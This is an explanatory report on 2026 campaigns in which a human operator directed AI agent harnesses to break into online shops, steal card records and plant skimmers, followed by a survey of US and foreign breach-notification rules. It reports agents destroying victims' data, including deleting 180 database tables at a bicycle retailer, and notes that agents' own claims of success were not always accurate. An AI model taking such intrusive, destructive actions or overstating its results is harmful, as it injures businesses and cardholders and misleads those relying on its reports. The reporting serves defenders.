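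The operator typed 1,951 instructions into Hermes over 260 sessions, an average of seven to eight per session. They were short and in Chinese, and most started an attack or told the agent what to do next. That is little work for a campaign against hundreds of shops, but more human direction than anyone has described in the October campaign.

Strix ran 146 times against 138 machines between 23 and 31 August, and the operator gave some of Strix's findings to Cairn. The operator launched 105 Cairn projects from 10 to 15 September, and Gambit counted at least 27 companies "compromised to varying degrees" in that period. If all 27 break-ins came from those projects, about one project in four succeeded, compared with roughly one in ten in the October campaign.

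Better preparation may explain part of the gap, since Cairn could start from weaknesses that Strix had already found. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт*, adds that the operator preferred shops running their own custom software, expecting them to be easier to hack. The comparison is loose because the two operators had different goals and Gambit's count includes partial break-ins.

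The widely quoted $25 is the operator's own average cost of scanning a target, whether or not a break-in followed. It is based on 101 completed scans, which cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each. Sela puts the full cost of the AI models at $12,000 to $18,000. Dividing that among only the 27 companies gives about $440 to $670 each, which overstates the cost per company because the operator had compromised at least tens of others since July.

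A count of 25 companies, attributed to Reuters, also circulates, but its basis is unclear. It may come from an earlier count or from confusing the price with the number of victims. Gambit, which had the server, reports 27.

The main findings rest on different kinds of evidence. The table gives the most likely basis for each.

| Finding | Figure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen card records | At least 600,000 unexpired, from two companies | Stolen data on the server |
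| Companies with skimmers | Five in the opening of Gambit's report, 19 in news coverage | Code on live websites or in the records of services that scan the web |
| Cairn projects, 10–15 September | 105 | Project records, more than half of them deleted |
| Companies compromised, 10–15 September | At least 27 | A mixture that includes the agents' own claims |

When Gambit could not check an agent's claim independently, it looked for support in the logs, such as a server's response or a list of the files the agent had reached. This test is sensible because an agent that misjudges its own success is unlikely to produce a convincing list of a company's files by accident. The count of 27 may still include one or two mistakes. Sela expects the true total to be higher, which is plausible because the operator had deleted many project records.

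The card count is probably the firmest of these figures because it doesn't depend on an agent's account of what happened.

### What the 600,000 records contain

All of the roughly 600,000 card records came from two companies. US banks issued 488,372 of the cards, or 79%, according to Antipov. That works out to a total of about 618,000, which is consistent with Gambit's "more than 600,000". The other 130,000 or so included thousands of cards from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland, Singapore, Australia and France.

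Constantin describes the 79% as belonging to US cardholders, which is slightly different from being issued by US banks, because some holders of American cards live abroad. The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, so an investigator can sort cards by country without knowing where the holders live.

The records are also not a count of people, since one person may have several cards. "Unexpired" means only that the date on the card had not passed. The unexpired cards may include some that a bank had already cancelled, for example because a customer had lost one.

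Gambit describes some of the victims without naming them, including a hospitality company in the Fortune 500 (a list of the largest American companies by revenue), a major US airline, a large private US distributor of industrial supplies and a US online fashion retailer. Sela says the operator had "some level of access" to their assets. That could mean anything from a login for a minor system to control of a web server, and it doesn't mean these companies lost card data.

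News accounts of Gambit's report do not identify the two companies that lost the 600,000 records. The airline and the hospitality company may or may not be among them. Each description also fits several businesses, so guesses at names are unreliable.

None of the four descriptions fits Deere, SharkNinja or Cummins. All three are publicly traded manufacturers, so none could be the private distributor. Gambit described only some of the 27 victims, but nothing it published points to any of the three.

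### Stored cards and skimmed cards

The September operator could get card details by copying records that a company had stored or by planting skimmers to capture new details. Antipov writes that the operator exported the 600,000 records from the two companies' systems, which suggests that they were stored records.

Gambit's figure of 600,000 excludes any cards that skimmers stole on other companies' websites, because all the records came from those two companies. It is therefore a minimum for the campaign's card theft, and the total could be much higher.

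The furniture shop in the earlier example left card payments to a payment company and stored no card numbers. Suppose a second shop stores its customers' card numbers so that they don't have to type them again. It encrypts the numbers, but its software has to decrypt them to take a payment, so the key must be somewhere the software can reach. An intruder who controls the server may be able to reach it too. Antipov describes a September break-in in which the agents found a shop's key and used it to decrypt stored card numbers. He does not say whether that shop was one of the two that the 600,000 records came from.

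Card industry rules forbid shops to keep a card's security code, the three or four digits printed on it, once the bank has approved a payment. Not every company follows this rule. If the two companies did, the thief could not use the stored records at shops that ask for the code, though some shops don't ask for it.

A skimmer copies what the customer types, and at most checkouts that includes the code. The table compares what each route usually exposes.

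| | Stored records | Skimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Card number and expiry date | Yes, if the company keeps them and the thief can decrypt them | Yes |
| Security code | Only if the company broke the rules | Yes, if the checkout asks for it |
| Name and billing address | Usually | Yes, if the customer types them |
| Customers at risk | Anyone whose card is on file | Anyone who types in a card while the skimmer is active |

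The last row shows how two companies could lose 600,000 records. If a shop takes 40 orders a day, a skimmer that runs for 30 days can catch at most 1,200 cards. If the same shop has stored the card details from every order for three years, an intruder could copy up to 43,800 records at once. Skimmed records are usually more complete, though, and the customers have only just used the cards.

The precautions also depend on how the card was stolen. If a thief copied a stored card, replacing it makes the stolen number useless, but a skimmer still on the checkout page will capture the new card when the holder next orders from that shop. A customer who last bought something there before the skimmer was planted is at risk only if the shop kept the card on file.

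It can be hard for a shop to tell whether a skimmer is gone for good. Constantin describes a US wine retailer where a scheduled task put the skimmer back every two minutes, even after the shop had installed a clean copy of its website. The shop might have honestly told a customer that it had removed the malicious code, even though the code would return within two minutes.

Cardholders can do little to find out whether they are affected, because Gambit has not named the shops. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), written about a later theft, advises them to look for the small "test" charges thieves make to check that a card works. It also recommends virtual or single-use card numbers for one-off purchases from unfamiliar sites. A single-use number is a good defence against both routes because it stops working after the first payment.

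An individual's financial loss is usually limited, because US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50. Debit cards are riskier, since the money leaves the holder's account straight away and the legal protection weakens if the holder is slow to report the theft. Replacing a card doesn't protect the holder from fake messages that use their stolen name and address.

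### How many websites had skimmers

Sela's report opens by saying that the operator installed skimmers on the websites of five companies. News coverage of the report gives 19 companies and more than 100 other websites, which Antipov adds together to get at least 119 sites.

The higher numbers were circulating by 25 September, three days after Gambit published its report. The news stories all cite Gambit, so the conflicting numbers probably come from two versions or two parts of that report. The figure of five may be an earlier count that nobody updated, or cover a narrower group of cases. Gambit called the report interim, so a revision is plausible.

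According to Antipov, Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 of the 27 targets it had listed. The other sites came from a wider search that an outside security researcher helped with, according to PCWPlus' *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével*. Antipov reports that these other sites were linked to the same infrastructure.

That link is good evidence that the same criminal, or at least the same criminal business, was behind the skimmers, but weaker evidence of how the skimmers got onto the websites. Someone may have broken into some of the sites by hand, or bought access to them from another hacker. So Gambit's evidence doesn't fully support the claim that AI agents put skimmers on 119 websites, although it may well be true.

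Regardless of how the skimmer got there, the wider search matters to customers because it found more than 100 shops that might otherwise have kept leaking card details without knowing it.

### Data that the agents destroyed

The September agents also deleted some of their victims' data. The best-documented case involves a bicycle retailer. According to Antipov, an agent created temporary tables in the shop's database while it processed stolen information. When it later cleaned up, it selected tables to delete by name, matched too many and deleted 180.

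PCWPlus also reports that some of the deleted tables were backups made by the retailer's administrators. A backup inside the same database protects a shop against an employee's mistake in one table, but offers little protection against an intruder who can delete anything in the database. A shop therefore also needs a copy on a separate system that the web server cannot change. The published accounts do not cover whether the retailer had such a copy or how long it took to recover.

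That deletion seems to have been accidental, but the operator intended others. Antipov reports that Hermes was instructed to delete the original payment information from a shop's database after stealing it. The likely purpose was to hide the theft, though the published accounts don't give a reason.

It is unclear how often this happened. In the summary of the report, Sela mentions one case in which an agent's cleanup destroyed a victim's data. But Sela later writes that the operator's playbook contained instructions that could disrupt a company by deleting data, and that this had happened in "some of the breaches". The news accounts describe only the bicycle retailer's case in any detail.

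Deleting a shop's records can harm its customers as well as the shop, because the shop normally uses those records to work out whose data an intruder saw. Without the records or a separate backup, it may know that card details were stolen but not which customers to warn. The banks may then be better able to warn them, if someone has recovered the stolen copy.

An operator who types only a few instructions per target is less likely to notice a bad command before it runs, though a human intruder could have made the same mistake, and careless cleanup scripts are much older than AI agents. Deleting the bicycle retailer's 180 tables also brought the operator no obvious benefit. It was likely to alert the shop, which might otherwise have kept taking orders with a skimmer on its checkout page.

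### Warnings, takedowns and new servers

Sela says Gambit contacted many of the affected organisations and worked to get the operator's infrastructure taken offline. Sela thanks the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners about security problems, for helping with both.

The stolen cards needed a separate response because the banks that issued them had no direct relationship with the hacked shops. Antipov reports that Gambit's team passed the card details to organisations that notify issuing banks. A bank can then cancel a card or watch it for fraud without waiting for the shop to announce the breach. Some cardholders may therefore have received a replacement card without learning which shop their details were stolen from.

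Because Gambit recovered the server, it had a list of stolen card numbers to give to the banks. If it had found only the skimmers, it could have warned the shops but not identified the stolen cards. Nobody has reported finding a similar list for the October campaign.

The takedowns did not end the September campaign. InternetUA reports that Gambit also worked with Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and that Cloudflare said the operator kept setting up new servers. Renting a server takes minutes, and the harnesses can be downloaded again for free. The operator may have lost logs and some access to victims, but could have kept copies of the stolen cards elsewhere.

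Taking down a server that receives skimmed cards is still worthwhile. A skimmer usually sends the details to a fixed address, so if that server is down, the thief gets nothing until someone changes the code on each infected site. Changing it on more than 100 sites would once have taken a lot of tedious work, but an operator with AI agents can probably do it much faster.

### Whether the same person ran both campaigns

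As of early December 2026, Gambit, NorForge and Reuters do not appear to have linked the September operator to the October hacker. According to Constantin, Gambit also did not tie its operator to any named group or country. PCWPlus notes that instructions in Chinese are not enough to make that connection.

*Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the September campaign on 24 September. The same journalist's October headline mentioned a "Chinese hacker", so readers could easily mistake the October article for a follow-up.

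Both campaigns used Chinese instructions and Cairn and targeted online shops, and both probably used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The shared model adds little evidence of a link, because a cheap model is an obvious choice for anyone who plans to attack hundreds of sites.

The October campaign began on 25 September, just after Gambit exposed the September operator and started getting servers taken down. That operator might well have started again on new servers. But a newcomer could also have started that week after reading in Gambit's report that Cairn worked well and cost little. The dates may also be a coincidence.

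The September operator often got in within hours and went on to steal cards, while the October hacker typically needed about 23 hours and seems to have wanted lasting access. These differences are only slight evidence that the two were different operators, because one person can change tools and goals within a week.

Fagerland also watched a card thief separately from the October hacker. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that thief was Gambit's operator. If so, two different people ran the two campaigns.

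Better evidence would be something two strangers are unlikely to share, such as a server, a login key, a hosting account or an unusual piece of skimmer code. Gambit has the contents of a staging server and NorForge has records from the October control panels, so the two companies could look for a match. Neither has published a comparison.

Proof of a common operator would not change where the 600,000 records came from. But it would show that the October hacker had already stolen cards on a large scale, which would be a reason to worry more about what the hacker intended to do with the access.

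### The 737,793 cards that SOCRadar found

On 30 November the security company SOCRadar reported that it had found another exposed server, holding 737,793 stolen card numbers. *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign against payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for shops. The operator scanned 26 payment and affiliate providers between 17 and 25 November, well after the October campaign became public.

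| | Gambit, 22 September | SOCRadar, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpired cards | At least 600,000 | 400,250 |
| Source of the cards | Two companies | Three payment processors |
| Where banks issued them | 79% in the United States | Mostly Spain, Britain, Australia, Lithuania, France, Germany and Canada |
| Harnesses | Strix, Cairn and Hermes | Strix, and probably Cairn |
| Average model cost per scan | About $25 | About $3 |
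| Named operator | None | None |

SOCRadar's headline number is larger than Gambit's, but it includes expired cards. Gambit found about 50% more unexpired cards than SOCRadar did. The issuing countries also differ, so the two servers are unlikely to have held mostly the same cards.

SOCRadar counted unique card numbers that ThreatRoundup describes as "structurally valid". That normally means a number has the right length and passes a simple arithmetic check, which catches typing errors but doesn't show whether a bank still honours the card.

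About a quarter of the cards, 184,965, came with their security codes, which makes them more useful to a thief, although the published totals do not show how many of these cards had expired. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server held stolen database exports, so at least one of the processors may have stored codes that it should have deleted.

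The victims, which SOCRadar did not name, were a Spanish payment platform, a British payment gateway and a company that handles high-risk payments for the Russian market. A theft from a processor can affect customers of many shops at once, even shops with secure websites, and those customers may never have heard of the processor. ThreatRoundup mentions online pharmacies, supplement sellers and betting sites among the businesses that such processors serve.

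The operator had arranged the card data in a format that criminal card shops use, but SOCRadar had not seen it for sale. SOCRadar notified the victims and offered the details to the issuing banks so that they could replace the cards.

SOCRadar has medium confidence that Cairn's agents extracted the cards, and low confidence about who the operator is. The September campaign also used Strix, Cairn and DeepSeek's models, which suggests a possible link, but anyone can get these tools. ThreatRoundup's summary includes server addresses and the fingerprints of two login keys from SOCRadar's investigation. Gambit and NorForge could check those against their own records, which would test the link much better than comparing tool names.

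## What official filings and breach notices can show

Nobody has reported finding a server that holds data from the October campaign. If the hacker copied customer records, the public would probably learn of it from notices that the victims are legally required to send to customers, regulators or investors. These requirements apply under different conditions, so a company may have to notify thousands of customers about a breach without having to tell its shareholders.

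### What listed companies must tell investors

Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins are listed in the United States, so they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a "material" cyber incident on Form 8-K, the form for news that companies must report before their next quarterly report. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important when deciding whether to invest.

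A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it may decide this long after discovering the break-in. If a company found a web shell on 19 October and concluded on Monday 2 November that the incident was material, its form was due on Friday 6 November. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but there is no fixed deadline for it. The US attorney general can postpone a filing by up to 60 days on grounds of national security or public safety, and in extraordinary circumstances by up to another 60 on grounds of national security alone.

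The form must cover the important facts about the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. A company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, so a filing about the October campaign might not identify the hacked website or the flaw.

Materiality is a high bar for a company as big as Deere, whose annual revenue is tens of billions of dollars. The theft of 50,000 names and addresses from a merchandise shop would matter to the customers but might not affect the share price. The SEC also expects companies to weigh qualitative factors, which could include damage to their reputation.

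Companies sometimes report incidents that they consider immaterial or haven't finished assessing. SEC staff said in May 2024 that these reports belong under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, the voluntary item for "other events", and not under Item 1.05, the mandatory item for material cyber incidents. The law firm Goodwin (2024) notes that this guidance isn't legally binding, but companies seem to have followed it. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. Levi Strauss used Item 8.01 on 7 August 2026 to report that an intruder had used deception to access three employees' computers and had copied corporate information, though the company believed that no consumer data was affected.

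An 8-K about the October campaign would not necessarily mean that the company thought the break-in was serious. The item number would be the first thing to check. Practical Privacy's *Living in a Material World* explains that a company that first reports an incident voluntarily and later decides it is material has to file again under Item 1.05 within four business days.

Freewritings reports that five banking trade associations asked the SEC on 10 April 2026 to rescind, or at least considerably narrow, the 8-K requirement and a related one for annual reports. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) repeats the associations' 2022 objection that a special disclosure item for cyber incidents favours one kind of risk over others. The SEC does not appear to have proposed a change by November, so the 2023 rule probably still applied throughout the October campaign.

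### State breach laws

Many of the hundred or so victims are probably private companies with no duty to file with the SEC, but every US state has a breach-notification law that can require them to notify customers. Which state's law applies generally depends on where the customer lives, so a shop in Ohio must follow California's rules for its Californian customers.

California's law applies when somebody acquires personal information without authorisation, according to the law firm Constangy. This is close to exfiltration as defined earlier, so a web shell alone would not trigger the law. The information must also be of a listed kind. A name counts if the thief also gets a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, medical information or certain other details. An email address counts with its password, and a card number counts with any code needed to use it. A list of names, delivery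 addresses and past orders generally does not count.

Most of the passwords and API keys on the hacker's control panels would not count either, because an API key identifies a program rather than a person. So the hacker could have copied secrets from dozens of companies without any of them having to notify customers.

Under the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a business must give notice even if the data is encrypted when it reasonably believes that a stolen key or credential could make the data readable. This rule would likely apply to the September break-in in which agents found a shop's decryption key.

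Since 1 January 2026, a business has had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach, or being told of it, to notify affected Californians. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025) describes two grounds for taking longer, which are the needs of law enforcement and the time needed to establish the scope of the breach and restore the system. The second could cover much ordinary investigation.

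If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the business must also send a sample of its letter to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying those affected, according to *SB 446*, the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The attorney general publishes these letters online. A company that discovered a qualifying theft on 19 October and took all the time allowed, without either extension, would have written to customers by 18 November and to the attorney general by 3 December. A public notice about the October campaign might therefore have appeared only this week, even if the company met both deadlines.

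New York also has a 30-day limit, but its law covers unauthorised access to private information as well as acquisition. A company could therefore have to send notices in New York, but not in California, if an intruder opened a customer database without copying anything. A business must also tell New York's attorney general about a breach, however few residents it affects. Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements* counts about thirty states that set no fixed number of days for notice.

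### Canada, Australia and Japan

The hacker also used agents to target shops in Canada, Australia and Japan, where companies must report certain breaches to a national privacy regulator. The table gives those countries' rules as of 2025, alongside the American ones.

| Place | Trigger | Deadline | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, listed companies | A material cyber incident | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors, through a public filing |
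| California | Someone acquires listed personal information without authorisation | 30 days from discovery, then 15 more for the attorney general | Affected residents; the attorney general if there are more than 500 |
| New York | Someone accesses or acquires private information without authorisation | 30 days from discovery | Affected residents, the attorney general and other state agencies |
| Canada (federal law) | A breach that creates a real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible | Affected people and the Privacy Commissioner |
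| Australia | A breach likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable | Affected people and the Information Commissioner |
| Japan | Several, including an actual or likely leak caused by hacking | A first report in three to five days and a full one within 60 | The Personal Information Protection Commission and affected people |

Japan's rule is the strictest for this kind of attack. When hacking is the likely cause, a company has to report even a suspected leak of personal data that affects only a few people. A Japanese shop that found such a problem on 19 October would have had to send the regulator a first report by about 24 October and a full one by 18 December.

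Canada and Australia leave more to the company, which has to estimate how much harm the breach might do. Canadian companies must keep a record of every breach for two years, including those too minor to report, and the regulator can ask to see it. Australia's law exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, so some of the smaller Australian shops on the hacker's list may not have had to tell anyone.

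A report to one of these regulators may not become public. The Australian regulator, for instance, publishes breach statistics but normally doesn't name the companies. Outsiders would usually hear about a breach there from the company's website or from a customer who gave a letter to a reporter.

### When an outside vendor runs the website

Cummins told Reuters that it was investigating a report about a website run by one of its vendors. Very little is known about that site, so a hypothetical example shows more clearly how duties divide between a company and its vendor. Suppose a manufacturer hires a vendor to run an online shop for branded jackets and spare parts. The manufacturer owns the customer list, and the vendor keeps it on a server with several other clients' lists.

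The vendor has the logs, so it has to do most of the investigating. California law requires a business that holds someone else's data to tell the owner about a breach immediately, and the owner then has 30 days to notify customers. If the vendor discovered a theft on 19 October but needed until 9 November to work out whose data was involved, the manufacturer's letters would be due on 9 December, and the attorney general's copy could follow as late as 24 December. A breach at a vendor can easily take several weeks longer to become public than the same breach on a company's own server.

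The contract between a manufacturer and its vendor may settle questions the law leaves open, such as how quickly the vendor must report a breach, whether the manufacturer can inspect the logs, and who sends and pays for the notification letters. SharkNinja told investors in March that its vendor contracts include cybersecurity and privacy provisions, according to Board Cybersecurity's *SharkNinja, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), but the company didn't describe them. The terms between Cummins and its vendor aren't public.

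Shops that accept payment cards must follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, under their contracts with the banks that process their payments. A shop that suspects a theft of card data must tell that bank immediately. The networks can then require an investigation by a forensic firm from an approved list, normally at the shop's expense. The firm reports to the bank and the networks, which can warn the banks that issued the cards, but the shop doesn't have to publish the findings.

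The name on the account with the bank also matters. If the vendor takes the payments and passes on a share, the vendor rather than the manufacturer must report to the bank, and it may also own the order records. The breach notice could then come from a company that customers have never heard of. A search of a public register for the manufacturer's name might find nothing, even though the vendor had filed a notice about the manufacturer's shop.

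The SEC's rule covers systems that a listed company uses as well as those it owns, so a listed manufacturer still has a duty to its investors to decide whether an incident in a vendor's systems is material. A privately owned vendor has no such duty.

### Filings by SharkNinja, Deere and Cummins

SharkNinja is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its head office in Needham, Massachusetts. According to the list in Intrinsic Alpha's *Financial Reports*, it filed Form 6-K, which foreign companies use, until November 2025. It then switched to Form 8-K and the other forms for American companies.

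The change affects when investors would learn of a breach. A foreign company has to report a material cyber incident to the SEC only after it has disclosed the incident elsewhere or been required to do so. SharkNinja now has the same four-day reporting deadline as Deere and Cummins.

The two latest SharkNinja filings found so far predate the October campaign. In its annual report of 2 March 2026, the company wrote that cyber threats, including past incidents, had not materially affected it and that it did not think they were reasonably likely to. It also described an outside firm that monitors its systems, software that responds to some incidents automatically, and frequent scans for weaknesses in "critical assets". A standalone support site may well not have counted as one, which would help explain how agents got into it, but SharkNinja hasn't said how it classed the site.

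SharkNinja's *Form 10-Q* (2026), filed on 5 August, covers the three months to the end of June. The next quarter's report would have been due around 9 November. It might not mention the break-in even if SharkNinja knew about it by then, because the quarter ended five days after the hacker started and quarterly reports don't need a section on cyber incidents.

Annual reports are more promising because companies must state in them whether cyber threats have materially affected them or are reasonably likely to. Deere's financial year ends around the start of November and it usually files in December, so its report will probably be the first of the three to cover the October campaign. Cummins normally files in February, and SharkNinja will probably file around the start of March 2027. All three could meet the requirement with a sentence about materiality that doesn't mention the October incident.

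Information about the three companies' responses comes from news coverage and SharkNinja's earlier filings, not from a search of any official register, so one or more of the companies may have filed something since 19 October. Readers can check EDGAR, the SEC's free public database of company filings, and the breach lists that California, Maine and some other states publish. Maine's list is particularly useful because it gives the total number of people affected nationwide.

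### What silence can mean

A thorough search could find no filings or notices for several reasons. The most reassuring is that the hacker took no data that requires a notice, which is also the most likely reason for SharkNinja's support site.

Silence from an ordinary online shop is harder to interpret. The hacker may have planted a web shell and not come back yet, or copied only names and addresses, which California's law doesn't cover. The shop may have notified 300 Californians, too few for the attorney general's list. It may also still be working out what happened, which the law allows.

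A company may also not know about the break-in. The notification deadlines generally start when a company discovers a breach or learns of it from someone else, so they would not yet have started for a shop that neither noticed the web shell nor read NorForge's warning. A missing notice is therefore not evidence that a company broke the law, and no regulator is known to have found that any victim of the October campaign did so.

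The absence of an SEC filing is even weaker evidence about customers, because the SEC's rule covers only what matters to investors. A state breach notice would be much better evidence. California requires such notices to give the kinds of information involved and, if known, the date of the breach. The statements that Deere and Cummins gave to Reuters included neither.

A notice might still be hard to connect with this hacker, because companies rarely describe an attacker's tools in letters to customers and Reuters named only three of the victims. A shop might report that an "unauthorised party" got into its website in late September, which would fit the October campaign and many other attacks. If the hacker kept the access for later or sold it, the theft could happen in 2027, and the shop might give that date without ever learning that the intruder had used a web shell from the previous autumn.
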